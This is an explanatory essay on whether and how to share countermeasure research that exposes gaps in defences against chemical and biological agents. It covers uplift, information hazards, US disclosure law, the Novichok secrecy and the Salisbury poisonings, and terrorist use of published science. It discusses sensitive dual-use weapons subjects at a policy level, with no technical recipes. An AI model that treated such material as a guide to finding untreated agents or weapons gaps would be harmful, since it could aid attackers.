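# Controlled disclosure of hazardous research: sharing defensive knowledge that also shows routes to misuse

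## Why can research on defences be dangerous to share?

Countermeasure research looks for ways to detect, prevent or treat the effects of a dangerous chemical or biological agent. It produces antidotes, vaccines, protective clothing, sensors and hospital plans. Scientists publish much of it in open journals, as they do other medical research. But a study of how well a defence works also shows where it fails, and scientists, journal editors and governments disagree about who should see this information.

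In an invented case, researchers test one treatment against five agents, A to E, and find that it works against A, B and C but does nothing against D and E. Doctors who read the paper learn what to stock and which patients need something else, but an attacker can use the same results to choose D or E.

How much the attacker gains from the paper depends on what they could already do. Suppose all five agents were equally easy to get and the attacker knew nothing about treatments. Choosing at random, they would pick an untreatable agent two times in five, but with the paper they could do so every time. This difference is usually called uplift, meaning the increase in a person's ability to do something compared with what they could do without the information or tool. The paper adds little uplift if D and E are far harder to obtain than the rest, or if any textbook already lists them as untreatable.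 If somebody finds a treatment for D and E a year after publication, the uplift lasts a year.

If specialists all know the usual five agents, they can tell that D and E have been cut from a paper that covers only the other three. A reported failure may also be a false alarm. In *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, the microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall (2018) describe how a journal withheld data on a new toxin that seemed to resist the available treatment, but the treatment later proved to work.

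Research of this sort is dual-use. The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) defines dual-use research as research done for peaceful and beneficial purposes whose results could also be deliberately misused to cause harm. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), American policy first used the term more narrowly, for work with both civilian and military uses, especially nuclear physics, and a 2004 report on biotechnology and terrorism helped shift its meaning towards the contrast between benefit and harm. Almost any biology fits the newer meaning, so the US government's biosecurity advisers coined a smaller category, "dual use research of concern", for work that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge open to direct misuse. Imperiale and Casadevall, who both sat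 on that advisory board, came to think that deciding what can "reasonably" be expected requires a judgement of risk that most scientists, reviewers and editors cannot make.

An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. Because the information is true, the ordinary scientific remedies of correction and retraction do not help. The WHO framework defines the terms more strictly. It calls information that could cause harm a hazard, and treats it as a risk only once the likelihood and severity of the harm are taken into account. This stricter usage suits the five-agent paper. The line about D and E is a hazard as soon as the researchers write it down, but whether it is a risk worth acting on depends on who could get hold of D or E, which the laboratory usually cannot determine.

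### The parts of a countermeasure report

Some parts of a paper on a countermeasure are more sensitive than others. Such a paper has roughly four parts: the threat the researchers chose, how they reproduced it for the test, the result, and the failures.

The choice of threat covers which agents the researchers chose and what kind of exposure they assumed. Defenders need this information to judge whether the test resembles the danger they face, since a treatment that works under one kind of exposure may work less well under another. An attacker can use the same information to learn what defenders expect and infer what they have neglected. Disclosing it often adds little risk, because the main threats are public knowledge. The risk is greater when the choice is based on intelligence reports or an unusual idea.

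To test a defence, researchers have to recreate some version of the threat. Their account of how they did so is the part most likely to contain practical knowledge useful for causing harm, and the part a doctor needs least. Removing it would make the research safer to share, but other scientists could not then check or repeat the work. A false success would go unchallenged, and someone might stockpile a defence that does not work.

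The result (what works, how well, how soon a patient needs it) mostly helps defenders, and publishing it may even discourage attacks. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) relies on "deterrence by denial", which means dissuading attackers by removing the benefit they would gain from an attack. This only works if attackers know the defence exists, which is a security argument for publicising it.

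The failures are the hardest findings to share safely. A drug developer needs to know about D and E to start work on them, and a hospital planner needs to know about them to avoid relying on the wrong drug. An attacker wants the same information. Editors can remove a method from a paper and keep the medical finding, but they can't reword a failure so that it helps only defenders. They can only control who reads it or when it is released.

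The biosecurity advisory board's questions for reviewing a manuscript, which the National Academies reproduce, cover similar concerns. One is whether the paper offers new scientific information that somebody could deliberately misuse, which chiefly concerns methods. Another is whether it exposes a weakness in public health preparedness, which concerns failures. The board also asks how soon anyone could act on the information. Somebody might be able to act on D and E at once, while a finding that needs years of further work leaves time to fix the weakness first.

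### From open publication to classification

Controlled disclosure means releasing a finding in part, late, or only to approved people, rather than publishing everything or nothing. In one form, managed access, somebody identifies and approves users before they receive data or tools.

| Choice | What readers get | Where it strains |
|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Everything, at once | Attackers and defenders learn of the failures on the same day |
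| Redaction | The paper without certain data or methods | Other scientists cannot check or build on the missing parts |
| Delay | Everything, later | Most defenders wait too, and somebody must decide when the wait ends |
| Managed access | A summary for all, the full record for approved users | Somebody must hold the record, choose the users and trust them |
| Classification | Nothing, unless the reader has clearance and a need to know | Many doctors and university researchers have no clearance |

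David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, described to the National Academies a system that combines these choices. It would speed a hazardous finding to people who could make good use of it and slow its spread to everyone else. He assumed that containment would eventually fail. The delay was meant to allow time for work that would make the finding less dangerous, after which everyone could have it. In the five-agent case, developers would hear about D and E now, and the public once a second treatment existed.

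Philip Campbell of *Nature* argued against redaction and selective circulation before the same committee. In 2012 the journal's editors adopted a general policy of neither redacting key findings nor sending them only to selected recipients. Campbell suggested that redaction disables peer review and later research. He thought selective circulation raised questions with no workable answer: who holds the data, what criteria determine who may see them, and how anything stays confidential once it reaches a university or a public health laboratory. He also feared that uncertainty about publication, and so about credit, would put young scientists off the field. Most of these objections concern the lack of an institution to manage sharing, and a trusted body with rules and a budget might answer several of them, though perhaps not the one about leaks.

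Any limit on sharing research also depends on acting early. By the time a manuscript reaches a journal, the researchers may have presented the work at conferences, discussed it with colleagues or posted it on a preprint server, where papers appear before peer review. The National Academies concluded that intervening early in a project is more appropriate than intervening at publication, and likely to be more effective. Early intervention is difficult in countermeasure research because nobody knows at the outset which agents will defeat the treatment.

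### The American rule of 1985

A Cold War directive has made the middle of that table hard to use in the United States. By the early 1980s, officials feared that the Soviet Union was collecting militarily useful science from American universities. The 1982 Corson report found that universities and open publication accounted for only a minor share of the technology that leaked. It favoured complete openness for most university research and classification for some. It also recognised a small "gray area" in which restrictions short of classification were appropriate, under strict conditions set out by the National Academies. The work had to be dual-use or directly military, in a field that moved quickly from basic science to application. Its release had to be likely to give adversaries a short-term military benefit, and only the United States or friendly nations could already have the knowledge.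 The report did not explicitly consider biology, and much of today's biology would probably fail the last condition.

President Reagan's administration adopted the openness and the classification but left out the grey area. In September 1985 the White House set out this choice in a directive known as NSDD-189, short for National Security Decision Directive 189. Its title is *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It covers federally funded "fundamental research": basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development. The products of such research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control, agencies are to classify the information. Each agency must decide whether to classify the work before it awards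 a grant, and must review its grants periodically. Agencies may not restrict the conduct or reporting of such research if it stays unclassified, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* said at the time that scientists had "fought hard for this policy". The policy gave them a clear rule and protected them from officials who might otherwise have invented vague restrictions. Its drawback, according to Imperiale and Casadevall, was that it allowed open publication or classification, "and nothing in between". When two influenza papers alarmed the government in 2011, classification was impractical because the scientists had already done the work in unclassified laboratories.

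Other rules also limit the government's power to keep hazardous research secret. It can generally classify only information that it owns, controls or had somebody produce for it, with exceptions for nuclear weapons and certain patent applications, so it could not usually classify a privately funded study of the five agents. The constitutional protection of free speech strongly limits any other attempt to suppress such a study. Under freedom-of-information law, the National Academies explain, the public can request unclassified information in the government's possession, even if the government does not own it, unless an exemption applies. An agency that gathered hazardous but unclassified findings into a restricted data bank, a central store that only approved users can read, would therefore need an exemption or a new law to withhold them from the public.

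Export controls, the rules on sending sensitive goods and knowledge to foreigners, can penalise caution. They largely exempt fundamental research because scientists intend to publish it. Scientists who voluntarily withhold part of their work may lose that exemption and need a licence to share the withheld part with a foreign colleague, even one who works in the United States. American citizens inside the country can still share it with one another freely. For a field with international teams, this is nearly the opposite of what managed access is meant to do.

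NSDD-189 limits the restrictions federal agencies may impose, but it does not oblige an author to write or an editor to print, so voluntary restraint is still possible. In a 2003 joint statement, editors of major life-science journals accepted that a paper's likely harm may sometimes outweigh its benefit, and that such a paper "should be modified or not published". But a National Academies committee found no agreed guidelines for when to modify a paper and when to refuse it. By the committee's reading, officials would need a revised directive or a specific statute to make restrictions in the grey area compulsory.

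People disagree about whether they should have one. Imperiale has argued that the directive dates from a time when the United States was well ahead of its adversaries, and that now that the lead has gone, temporarily slowing access to dangerous information is a sensible alternative to releasing it immediately. Other participants in the same discussions drew the opposite conclusion from the loss of that lead. They said that if laboratories in many countries can make and publish the finding anyway, effort should go into working out what is dangerous and countering it by technical or regulatory means. Their argument is strong for discoveries that several groups are about to make, but weaker for the failure of one particular treatment, which perhaps only its developer has tested.

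The directive has outlasted the Cold War. Early in 2026, *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities*, a Mondaq article for university lawyers, described it as still current but said worries about China were putting its premise under pressure. Those worries have mostly led to controls on people and institutions. The White House strategy of August 2026 includes closer tracking of who receives federal research money, a ban on funding fundamental research at high-risk entities, and automated vetting of proposals. It also calls for reducing over-classification. Vetting may keep a hostile researcher out of the laboratory, but an honest one still has to decide what to do with the line about D and E.

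A middle course between secrecy and open publication might keep most of the benefit of sharing countermeasure research at less risk, if it had better institutions behind it than American law has so far supplied. AI developers and government institutes now face a similar choice about what to share from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether an AI model could give substantial help towards serious harm. The findings they publish can also name a threat, describe a way of imitating it, and show where the safeguards held and where they failed. Conclusions about countermeasure research may not hold for these evaluations without separate evidence, because an attacker may be able to do different things with a published weakness in a model than with D and E.

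## What is gained by sharing countermeasure research, and what does secrecy cost?

When a laboratory shares countermeasure research, other people can check it. Suppose the treatment in the five-agent paper seemed to work against B only because the researchers gave it unrealistically early. A second team that repeats the experiment with a longer delay will discover the problem before a hospital relies on the treatment. Checking also corrects false alarms, such as the one over the supposedly untreatable toxin. These are likely to last longer when fewer people can examine the data.

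Claims about Novichoks, a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret, have had very little checking. Nerve agents are poisons that stop the body from regulating nerve signals. No published experiment supports the common assumption that Novichoks are several times more toxic than VX, one of the best-known older nerve agents, according to *Review of Possible Therapies in Treatment of Novichoks Poisoning and HAZMAT/CBRNE Approaches* (Noga, Michalska and Jurowski, 2023). The high figures came from Vil Mirzayanov, a Russian chemist turned whistleblower. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) notes that recent computer modelling does not agree with them.

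Publishing also saves people from repeating work. If a company tests a drug against D, sees it fail and doesn't publish the result, a laboratory in another country may repeat the test a few years later on more animals. Researchers at the German armed forces' institute of pharmacology and toxicology try to use fewer animals. *Development of antidotes* (2007) describes how they test antidotes early on human material and build computer models of how an antidote would act in different poisonings. Other laboratories can use these methods only if they know about them.

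Researchers need much more detail to compare countermeasure studies than clinicians need to prepare for a poisoning. Two teams can give the same drug to different species, at different times after exposure, and correctly report that it worked in one study and failed in the other. To find out which difference mattered, a third team needs to know how each of them reproduced the threat. A doctor who may see one such poisoning in a career needs to know how to recognise it, whether the standard treatment applies and how to protect the staff.

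Openness can also reassure other countries. A defensive laboratory handles dangerous agents, so from outside it may look like an offensive one. A writer in *Chemistry in Australia* asked what level of research or stockpiling would suggest that a country had moved from countermeasures to weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union asked each other similar questions in 1988. In July, the United States asked about a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and a military microbiology facility there. The Soviet Union replied in August and, according to a US State Department cable, asked for fuller information on every laboratory with a Pentagon contract for protection against biological agents.

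Published research answers some of these questions in advance, which is partly why the chemical weapons treaty has a data bank and declarations on protective work. But a government can publish its antidote research and hide everything else. The Soviet Union claimed in 1980 to have stopped producing chemical weapons, though its own scientists later said that it had not, according to a British public inquiry's *Report into the death of Dawn Sturgess* (Hughes, 2025).

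### Why sharing matters more here than in ordinary medicine

If a laboratory hides a bad result about an antidote to chemical weapons, other doctors have few chances to discover the problem themselves, because these poisonings are rare. With a blood-pressure drug, they could run their own trials, because there are always more patients. *Development of antidotes* describes the antidotes as "orphan drugs", medicines with too few patients to interest the pharmaceutical industry much, and says the research is therefore mainly a matter for armies. As a result, few laboratories do this work, and many of them are in organisations with a habit of secrecy.

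The drugs usually cannot be tested on people. In July 1997 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked the public when, if ever, it would be ethical to expose volunteers to toxic substances to test an antidote. *FDA Experience with Medical Countermeasures under the Animal Rule* reports that the agency received nine comments. One suggested that developers who were confident in their drugs should volunteer as subjects. The Department of Defense strongly opposed exposing anyone, and said that doses too small to kill would be uninformative. The FDA also asked what could replace evidence from people. Public Citizen's lawyers said that approving an antidote on animal data would be illegal.

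In 2002 the FDA adopted the Animal Rule, which allows approval based on animal efficacy data. The rule applies only to serious or life-threatening conditions, and only when no other route to approval is available. Developers must still show in human trials that the product is safe, according to *Vaccine Licensure in the Absence of Human Efficacy Data*. According to *γ-Tocotrienol as a Promising Countermeasure for Acute Radiation Syndrome*, they must also understand how the agent causes damage and how the drug prevents it, and must normally show that the drug works in more than one animal model. Raxibacumab, an anthrax treatment, was approved under this rule, with animal efficacy trials replacing human ones, according to *Approval of Raxibacumab for the Treatment of Inhalation Anthrax*.

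If the trials of an ordinary drug were misleading, doctors will probably notice once thousands of patients have taken it. An antidote may sit in a warehouse for years, and doctors treating the victims of an attack could be the first to discover that its tests were misleading. Independent checks of the animal data therefore have to catch many of the errors that experience with patients would reveal for other drugs. Human evidence is very scarce. The German researchers confirmed one of their laboratory predictions in humans, but only in a single patient with pesticide poisoning.

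The same scarcity is also a reason to withhold results. If only two laboratories have tested a treatment against D, an attacker has few other places to learn that it fails.

### The Novichok case

The Novichok programme began in the 1970s at a Soviet state research institute. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, some of the scientists involved said publicly that Russia was continuing the work. One of them, Mirzayanov, had ended his career at the institute as head of the department for countering foreign technical intelligence. According to IDSA (2018), an Indian defence research institute, he and another chemist, Lev Fedorov, described the programme in the early 1990s in a *Moscow News* article called "A Poisoned Policy". They revealed the programme's existence, but not the agents' chemical structures.

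The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, bans the use of any chemical as a poison against people, whether or not the treaty lists it. The treaty's lists, or schedules, determine which chemicals governments must declare and inspectors must check. Western governments knew about Novichoks, a new class of nerve agent, by the 1990s but did not try to have them listed. Costanzi and Koblentz say the governments feared that they would expose their intelligence sources and methods, and that publicising the agents would help others to acquire them.

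In *Assassinations and Top Secret Chemicals* (2019), Koblentz told the journalist Richard Stone that governments also feared listing the agents would force them to regulate the ingredients, which could hamper the chemical industry and give enemies clues about production. For years the US government classified the agents as top secret. These explanations come from researchers looking back, because governments could not have explained their silence at the time without breaking it.

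In 2009 Mirzayanov published the structures in a book. That April the US State Department sent a confidential cable, *Australia Group* (2009), to American diplomats who were about to attend a London meeting of the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate export controls on chemical and biological materials. In the cable, which later leaked, the department told them to avoid any substantive discussion of the book and to report anyone who raised it. If asked, they were to say they were unfamiliar with the issue and quietly suggest that it was "best left to experts in capitals". The other attendees were officials from friendly governments who could have agreed to control the ingredients, but the group added such ingredients to its list only after a Novichok had killed someone.

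On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia collapsed in Salisbury, England. Attackers had put a Novichok on his front-door handle. Two police officers who went to the house also fell ill. On 30 June, in nearby Amesbury, Dawn Sturgess collapsed after spraying her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the same agent. She died on 8 July. Her partner, Charlie Rowley, was poisoned but survived. Hughes concluded that Russia had made the agent. Russia denies this and says it never had a Novichok programme.

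The British government now spoke openly about what it had long kept quiet. In a statement quoted in Kelle's *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, it told the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, that Russia had failed "for many years" to declare programmes dating from the 1970s. In April 2018 Britain's national security adviser wrote to NATO that the public accounts of the programme were credible and matched intelligence that Russia had still been making and storing small quantities of Novichok agents in the 2000s. Britain evidently did have intelligence sources on the programme, so its earlier fear of exposing them had some basis.

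Changing the lists took about two years. The OPCW's director-general asked for information on new nerve agents in May 2018, and the organisation's scientific advisers recommended considering an update. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed one on 25 October. Russia submitted a rival proposal on 30 November and objected to the three countries' proposal in April 2019. It dropped the most disputed part of its own proposal in September, and the treaty's members adopted both proposals by consensus in November. The changes, the first ever made to the lists, took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 years after the treaty opened for signature.

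Officials stayed cautious even as they made the agents subject to inspection. As of April 2020, the OPCW had not released its scientific advisers' report. It did not publish the details of Russia's proposal either, but these became public when the US Commerce Department asked for comments on how the changes might affect business. Kelle points out that the word "Novichok" does not appear in the amended lists or the OPCW's supporting documents. In December 2025, five years after the listing, Hughes left the structures out of his report because he did not want to help anyone trying to make the agents.

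### Did secrecy delay treatments?

Stone expected in 2019 that the new openness would encourage research into how the agents work and how to treat them. There is little evidence that it did. For *A complete, evidence-based review on novichok poisoning*, Charejoo, Arabfard and colleagues (2023) searched the medical literature and found 98 articles, of which they used 83. That is a fair number for such a rare poisoning, but it does not show how many articles reported new experiments, or how many scientists would have written theirs without the new openness. In the same year, Noga and colleagues said there was still too little information about the identity of the agents, and they based their treatment guidance on poisonings with related chemicals.

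If the missing structures had been the main obstacle, research should have picked up after Mirzayanov published them in 2009. Fourteen years later, Noga and colleagues could cite no published experiment supporting even the most common claim about toxicity. Perhaps scientists did not trust structures that no government would confirm, in which case secrecy would have held research back. But they may also have lacked money or a laboratory licensed to handle nerve agents, and openness would not have supplied either.

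The older nerve agents are a better test. Scientists have known about nerve agents since the middle of the twentieth century, and sarin and VX were on the treaty's lists from the start. Yet experts told Hughes that some therapies sometimes succeed but there is no certain antidote. If decades of research on the openly listed agents did not produce a cure, an earlier listing probably would not have produced one for Novichoks. It might have brought smaller improvements, such as better diagnostic tests or more evidence on which existing drugs help. The experts thought Novichoks were likely to be harder to counter than some other nerve agents, so research specifically on them would have been useful.

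Five of the six people poisoned in Salisbury and Amesbury survived, which suggests that existing treatment, backed by intensive care, largely worked, though not quickly or completely. Nick Bailey, one of the police officers, returned to duty only after ten months, according to McLeish's *Use of novichok agents*. Rowley has lasting ill effects. With only six patients and no good way of knowing how much of the agent each absorbed, nobody can say how much the treatment contributed.

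Spectator Australia reported that the inquiry concluded no medical treatment could have saved Sturgess. This finding covers only the treatments that existed, so it doesn't rule out a drug that earlier research might have produced. But she suffered a cardiac arrest and severe brain damage from lack of oxygen despite prompt and skilled care, so even a much better antidote would have had very little time to work.

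Secrecy might have harmed preparedness more than drug development. British government scientists evidently knew something about the agent, since the prime minister made a public statement on the Salisbury attack eight days after it happened. But according to Coast FM, Hughes found that before 2018 there had been no need to train ordinary ambulance crews or anyone else beyond specialist medics, because nobody expected a nerve agent attack in an English city. He thought the wider training given after the attack was appropriate but should have reached more people.

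According to The Independent, Sturgess's family said the training should also have warned that responders might miss the symptoms. Bevan Brittan, the law firm that represented the regional ambulance service at the inquiry, says that the shortcoming made no difference to the treatment of Sturgess or Rowley, and that first responders now receive additional guidance. The firm's client had an interest in that conclusion. General training in recognising nerve-agent poisoning does not require knowing the structure of a secret agent, so hospitals could have had more of it without any information being declassified.

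The most damaging silence in the case may have been the lack of a public warning, which had nothing to do with research. After the Salisbury attack, officials considered telling the public not to pick up unfamiliar objects. A planning paper in mid-March described three ways in which more of the agent might turn up, including somebody finding a discarded container. The accompanying email advised limited circulation. No public warning followed until after Sturgess was poisoned. An official interviewed in June, before she fell ill, said that officials had agreed "not to stoke panic" over a hypothetical danger. Hughes recognised that widespread alarm could have swamped doctors and police with calls. Still, a warning about stray containers would have given an attacker nothing useful, so the argument for withholding it rested on fear of panic, not on any information hazard.

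### What did the governments' silence achieve?

The governments that kept quiet had a reasonable case. The agents' structures stayed out of the public literature from the opening of the treaty in 1993 until Mirzayanov's book in 2009, so anyone who wanted to copy the agents had little more than newspaper accounts to work from. If listing the agents earlier would have produced only modest medical gains, those 16 years of secrecy may have been justified.

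The protection that secrecy gave is harder to judge. The best-known poisonings, in Salisbury in 2018 and of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020, both involved people with Russian enemies, and Hughes attributed the Salisbury agent to Russia, which had known the secret all along. There is no known terrorist use. Secrecy may have prevented it, or the agents may simply be too difficult for most people to make. Experts told the inquiry that producing the Salisbury agent safely, and to the quality found there, would be very hard without a state's facilities. No terrorist use is known since 2009 either, which suggests that difficulty was at least part of the reason. Secrecy may have been a greater obstacle to other governments, which have the facilities.

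Silence could still have been useful after the book came out. Readers of an unconfirmed memoir can't be sure that its chemistry is right, and a government that discusses the book seriously makes them more confident that it is. This argument isn't in the leaked cable, but it would explain why American diplomats had to claim not to know about a book that anyone could buy. The silence also kept friendly governments from discussing controls on the ingredients, which potential suppliers could read about in the book.

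It is also uncertain how an earlier listing would have affected Russia. Hughes was sure that Russia had Novichoks in 1997 and that it left them out of its declaration under the treaty. An earlier listing would have made that omission easier to challenge. But the treaty already required Russia to declare all its chemical weapons, listed or not, and a government willing to conceal Novichoks might have done so even if they had been listed.

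Governments could have avoided some of the harm from secrecy without publishing the research. In April 2020, Costanzi and Koblentz were still calling for the OPCW to update its reference data, train and equip its inspectors, and prepare its approved laboratories to test for the agents. Governments could have started much of this work years earlier, in confidence, with a few laboratories. That would have meant trusting those laboratories with the agents' structures and, in the 1990s, risking revealing how Western intelligence had obtained them.

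## When does the help to an attacker outweigh the benefit of publishing?

Western governments kept quiet about Novichoks partly because they feared that publicity would help others to acquire them. Whether such a fear is reasonable depends on what an attacker would gain. Countermeasure research can draw an attacker's attention to a threat they had not considered, or show them a gap in the defences, as the line about agents D and E does. It can supply a method, usually in the researchers' account of how they recreated the threat. It can also gather scattered public facts in one place. There is historical evidence for some of these kinds of help and very little for others.

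### Drawing attention to a threat

After Kabul fell in November 2001, *Wall Street Journal* reporter Alan Cullison bought two computers there for $1,100. According to ArtsJournal (2004), somebody had stolen them from al-Qaeda's central office the night before the city fell. Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, had been the main user of one, which held nearly a thousand text documents. Taipei Times (2002) reported that a US intelligence official had confirmed that al-Qaeda had apparently used the machine.

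One document was a letter of 15 April 1999 from Zawahiri to Mohammed Atef, al-Qaeda's military commander, which the journalist Peter Bergen excerpted in his book *The Osama bin Laden I Know*. Zawahiri wrote of chemical and biological weapons that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He said the enemy had done this by repeatedly expressing concern that people could make such weapons simply, from easily available materials. Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files* reports that the computer also held the outline of a project to develop them.

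We rarely have an attacker's own account of where an idea came from, but this one probably overstates the role of Western warnings. The nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo subway had been world news four years earlier, so the warnings can't have been al-Qaeda's only source. Harmouch (2026) describes the group's interest as a longstanding ambition that its leaders regarded as an obligation, and bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty. People with that attitude would probably have become interested eventually without the warnings.

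*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives an older case. When Western powers renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, Japan concluded that those powers thought the weapons useful, which inspired its own programme. In both cases the attackers were reacting to what governments said about a whole class of weapons rather than to a scientific paper. Since every government and terrorist group now knows that the class exists, a new paper can only draw attention to something narrower, such as an agent that most people have overlooked.

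Lewis and colleagues warn that late attempts at secrecy advertise the finding and reveal to attackers which approaches experts consider most dangerous. A public dispute about a paper may do this more effectively than the paper itself.

The warnings Zawahiri noticed were also misleading, because these weapons turned out to be hard to make. Al-Qaeda put people and money into a programme that never produced an attack. Officials who want to warn the public without attracting imitators would probably do better to be accurate about how hard the weapons are to make.

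### Gaps, methods and scattered facts

In 2001, Australian scientists trying to control mouse populations reported that a genetically altered mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and critics feared that somebody might use the same idea to defeat the smallpox vaccine. Others thought the paper helped defenders by showing that they couldn't rely on a vaccine alone, and it prompted work on drugs against smallpox. Nobody is known to have used the finding in an attack.

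There is better evidence that weapons programmes want to get past treatments. *Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014) reports that Soviet scientists at three institutes spent 20 years developing a strain of plague that resisted antibiotics. They would presumably have welcomed a publication describing a gap in treatment that already existed. This shows a demand for such information, but not that anyone has used a published failure.

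For methods, the main historical example is again al-Qaeda. In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) say that Zawahiri began an anthrax programme after studying Western biomedical publications. They say he copied methods from articles in leading journals, and that the group built a rudimentary laboratory based on this reading. Their account is second-hand, relying on a 2004 magazine article by Cullison and a 2009 history from the Combating Terrorism Center, *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. If it is right, al-Qaeda got a plan and some encouragement from open journals but not a weapon, since by the same account the programme ended before the group could spread anything.

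The evidence is thinnest for harm from gathering scattered facts. Suppose one paper reports that D defeats the treatment and another, in a different field, reports that a common detector misses it. A review article that puts both findings in one table contains nothing new, but it saves the attacker a search they might never have thought to make. Lewis and colleagues compare such facts to the pieces of a puzzle. A single piece is less hazardous when many others are missing, and the most hazardous piece is the one hardest to find. They don't describe any attacker who relied on a compilation.

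A restricted data bank is also a compilation, and it would help a thief for the same reason it helps defenders. Biological AI models trained on published data may come to do some of this compiling automatically.

### The skill that papers leave out

In CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at West Point, Bergen reviews what terrorists have done with chemical and biological weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had recruited scientists and held hundreds of millions of dollars, killed 13 people when it released a nerve agent in Tokyo's crowded, enclosed subway. It also spent four years trying and failing to produce and spread two pathogens. The Islamic State at one point ruled and taxed more people than live in New York City, yet its chemical weapons remained crude. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce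 Ivins, a government biological weapons researcher, had sent them. He already had the training and the access, so journal articles could have taught him very little.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye explain this record by how much skill scientific papers leave out. A methods section is usually a brief overview and seldom mentions what went wrong. In 2010 scientists at the J. Craig Venter Institute, an American genetics laboratory, described how they created a bacterial cell with a synthetic set of genes. Their paper covered the difficulties of one stage in two sentences, but in interviews the scientists said that this stage had failed routinely for two years and that the person responsible for it had asked to move to another project.

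Some of the missing skill is hard to put into words. One of the institute's researchers sat beside the expert and tried to copy her work, using the same materials. He got 20 successful results, compared with her 2,000 or so. In another case, a scientist who had worked for six years in a New York virus laboratory could not repeat his own work when he went home to Belgium. In weapons programmes, something that works in a laboratory may also fail during large-scale production or release. Large Soviet teams, which included the scientists who had designed the original strains, still needed about five years to scale up their anthrax and smallpox weapons.

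Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye conclude that fears about publishing the 2011 influenza papers were exaggerated. They complain that the American biosecurity advisory board interviewed the lead authors and influenza experts, but not the people who had done the bench work. They suggest that future reviewers should question the technicians, visit the laboratory if they can, and include somebody who has handled the organism.

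Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They mention that the drug company Amgen could not reproduce 89% of the findings in 53 major cancer papers. The experiments may have needed unusual skill, but many of the findings may also have been wrong, and that would not stop an attacker from using a hazardous finding that is right. The researcher who got 20 results instead of the expert's 2,000 still got 20, and for some purposes a few would be enough. Attackers can also recruit skilled people, as Aum Shinrikyo did, and techniques that once took a specialist years may become routine.

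Their argument also applies mainly to methods. Reading that a treatment fails against D takes no laboratory skill, so anyone who can already obtain the agents can use that finding immediately. With published failures, governments and insiders with real capabilities are therefore a greater worry than the amateurs usually mentioned in warnings about openness.

AI may reduce the amount of skill an attacker needs. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), also from RAND, argues that existing models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Bergen thinks that American officials greatly exaggerated the terrorist threat after 2001, but he now expects AI and synthetic biology to lower the barriers, partly because the leaders of AI companies are themselves raising the alarm. Their warnings are weaker evidence than a test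 would be. Even good guidance may not give a novice the manual skill of the Venter Institute's expert, and only experiments with people in laboratories could show how much of that skill a model can replace.

### Why do reviewers flag so few studies?

Reviewers who check biology research for misuse risks find very few, which suggests that countermeasure research may not often help attackers. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) collects the available figures. Editors at the American Society for Microbiology's journals sent three manuscripts from a sample of 16,000 submissions for extra security review. The Nature Publishing Group identified dual-use potential in 28 of the 74,000 biology submissions it received between 2005 and 2008, and rejected none of them for that reason. The Wellcome Trust, a large British funder of medical research, flagged two grant applications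 between 2009 and early 2014, and turned down both because the science wasn't good enough.

A low rate of concerns across all submissions is unsurprising, since most microbiology has nothing to do with weapons, and there may be little to find. But American spending on biodefence research had risen by billions of dollars after 2001, and Rappert thought it remarkable that so much relevant work had produced so few concerns.

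He gives several reasons to doubt the reviews. They usually depend on scientists to recognise the danger in their own work, and surveys suggest that few scientists have thought much about it. Reviewers look at one paper at a time, and since almost every paper builds on earlier ones, somebody can nearly always say the dangerous idea was already public. Reviewers also tend to assume that research will bring benefits but ask for proof of any risk.

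Scientists may be acting on concerns that never appear in the formal reviews. In a 2007 survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, nearly one in six respondents said they had changed their research in some way because of worries about bioterrorism. Only 16% of those contacted completed the survey, and worried scientists may have been more likely to answer, so the true share could be much lower, though it is probably still well above one in 2,600.

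The small number of known attacks isn't very reassuring either, because attackers don't reveal which publications they used and state weapons programmes are secret. The best evidence about what al-Qaeda read became public because a thief sold a computer to a journalist. Misuse can also come long after publication, as the 20 years of Soviet work on plague suggest.

Suppose that scientists had published 1,000 papers of a certain kind and nobody had misused any of them. If each paper really had a three in 1,000 chance of being misused, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no misuse. A three in 1,000 risk is tolerable if misuse would harm ten people, but very bad if it could start a pandemic. A clean record is therefore useful evidence about moderate harms that would occur fairly often, but it is very weak evidence about rare catastrophes, and it doesn't show that they are likely.

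### Three frameworks for deciding

Past cases can't settle the matter, so several groups have suggested ways for researchers to reason about it. Lewis and colleagues offer three principles. Before they begin, researchers should try to predict which work will produce hazardous information. They should consider how much the information would help both well-meaning and malicious people, and disclose it in the way that puts malicious people at the greatest disadvantage.

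Applying the second principle requires some idea of who the attackers are. A small number of sophisticated attackers probably know the easily discovered facts already, so sharing those facts mostly helps defenders. But when attackers are numerous and unsophisticated, many of them might never find even these facts unless someone publishes them.

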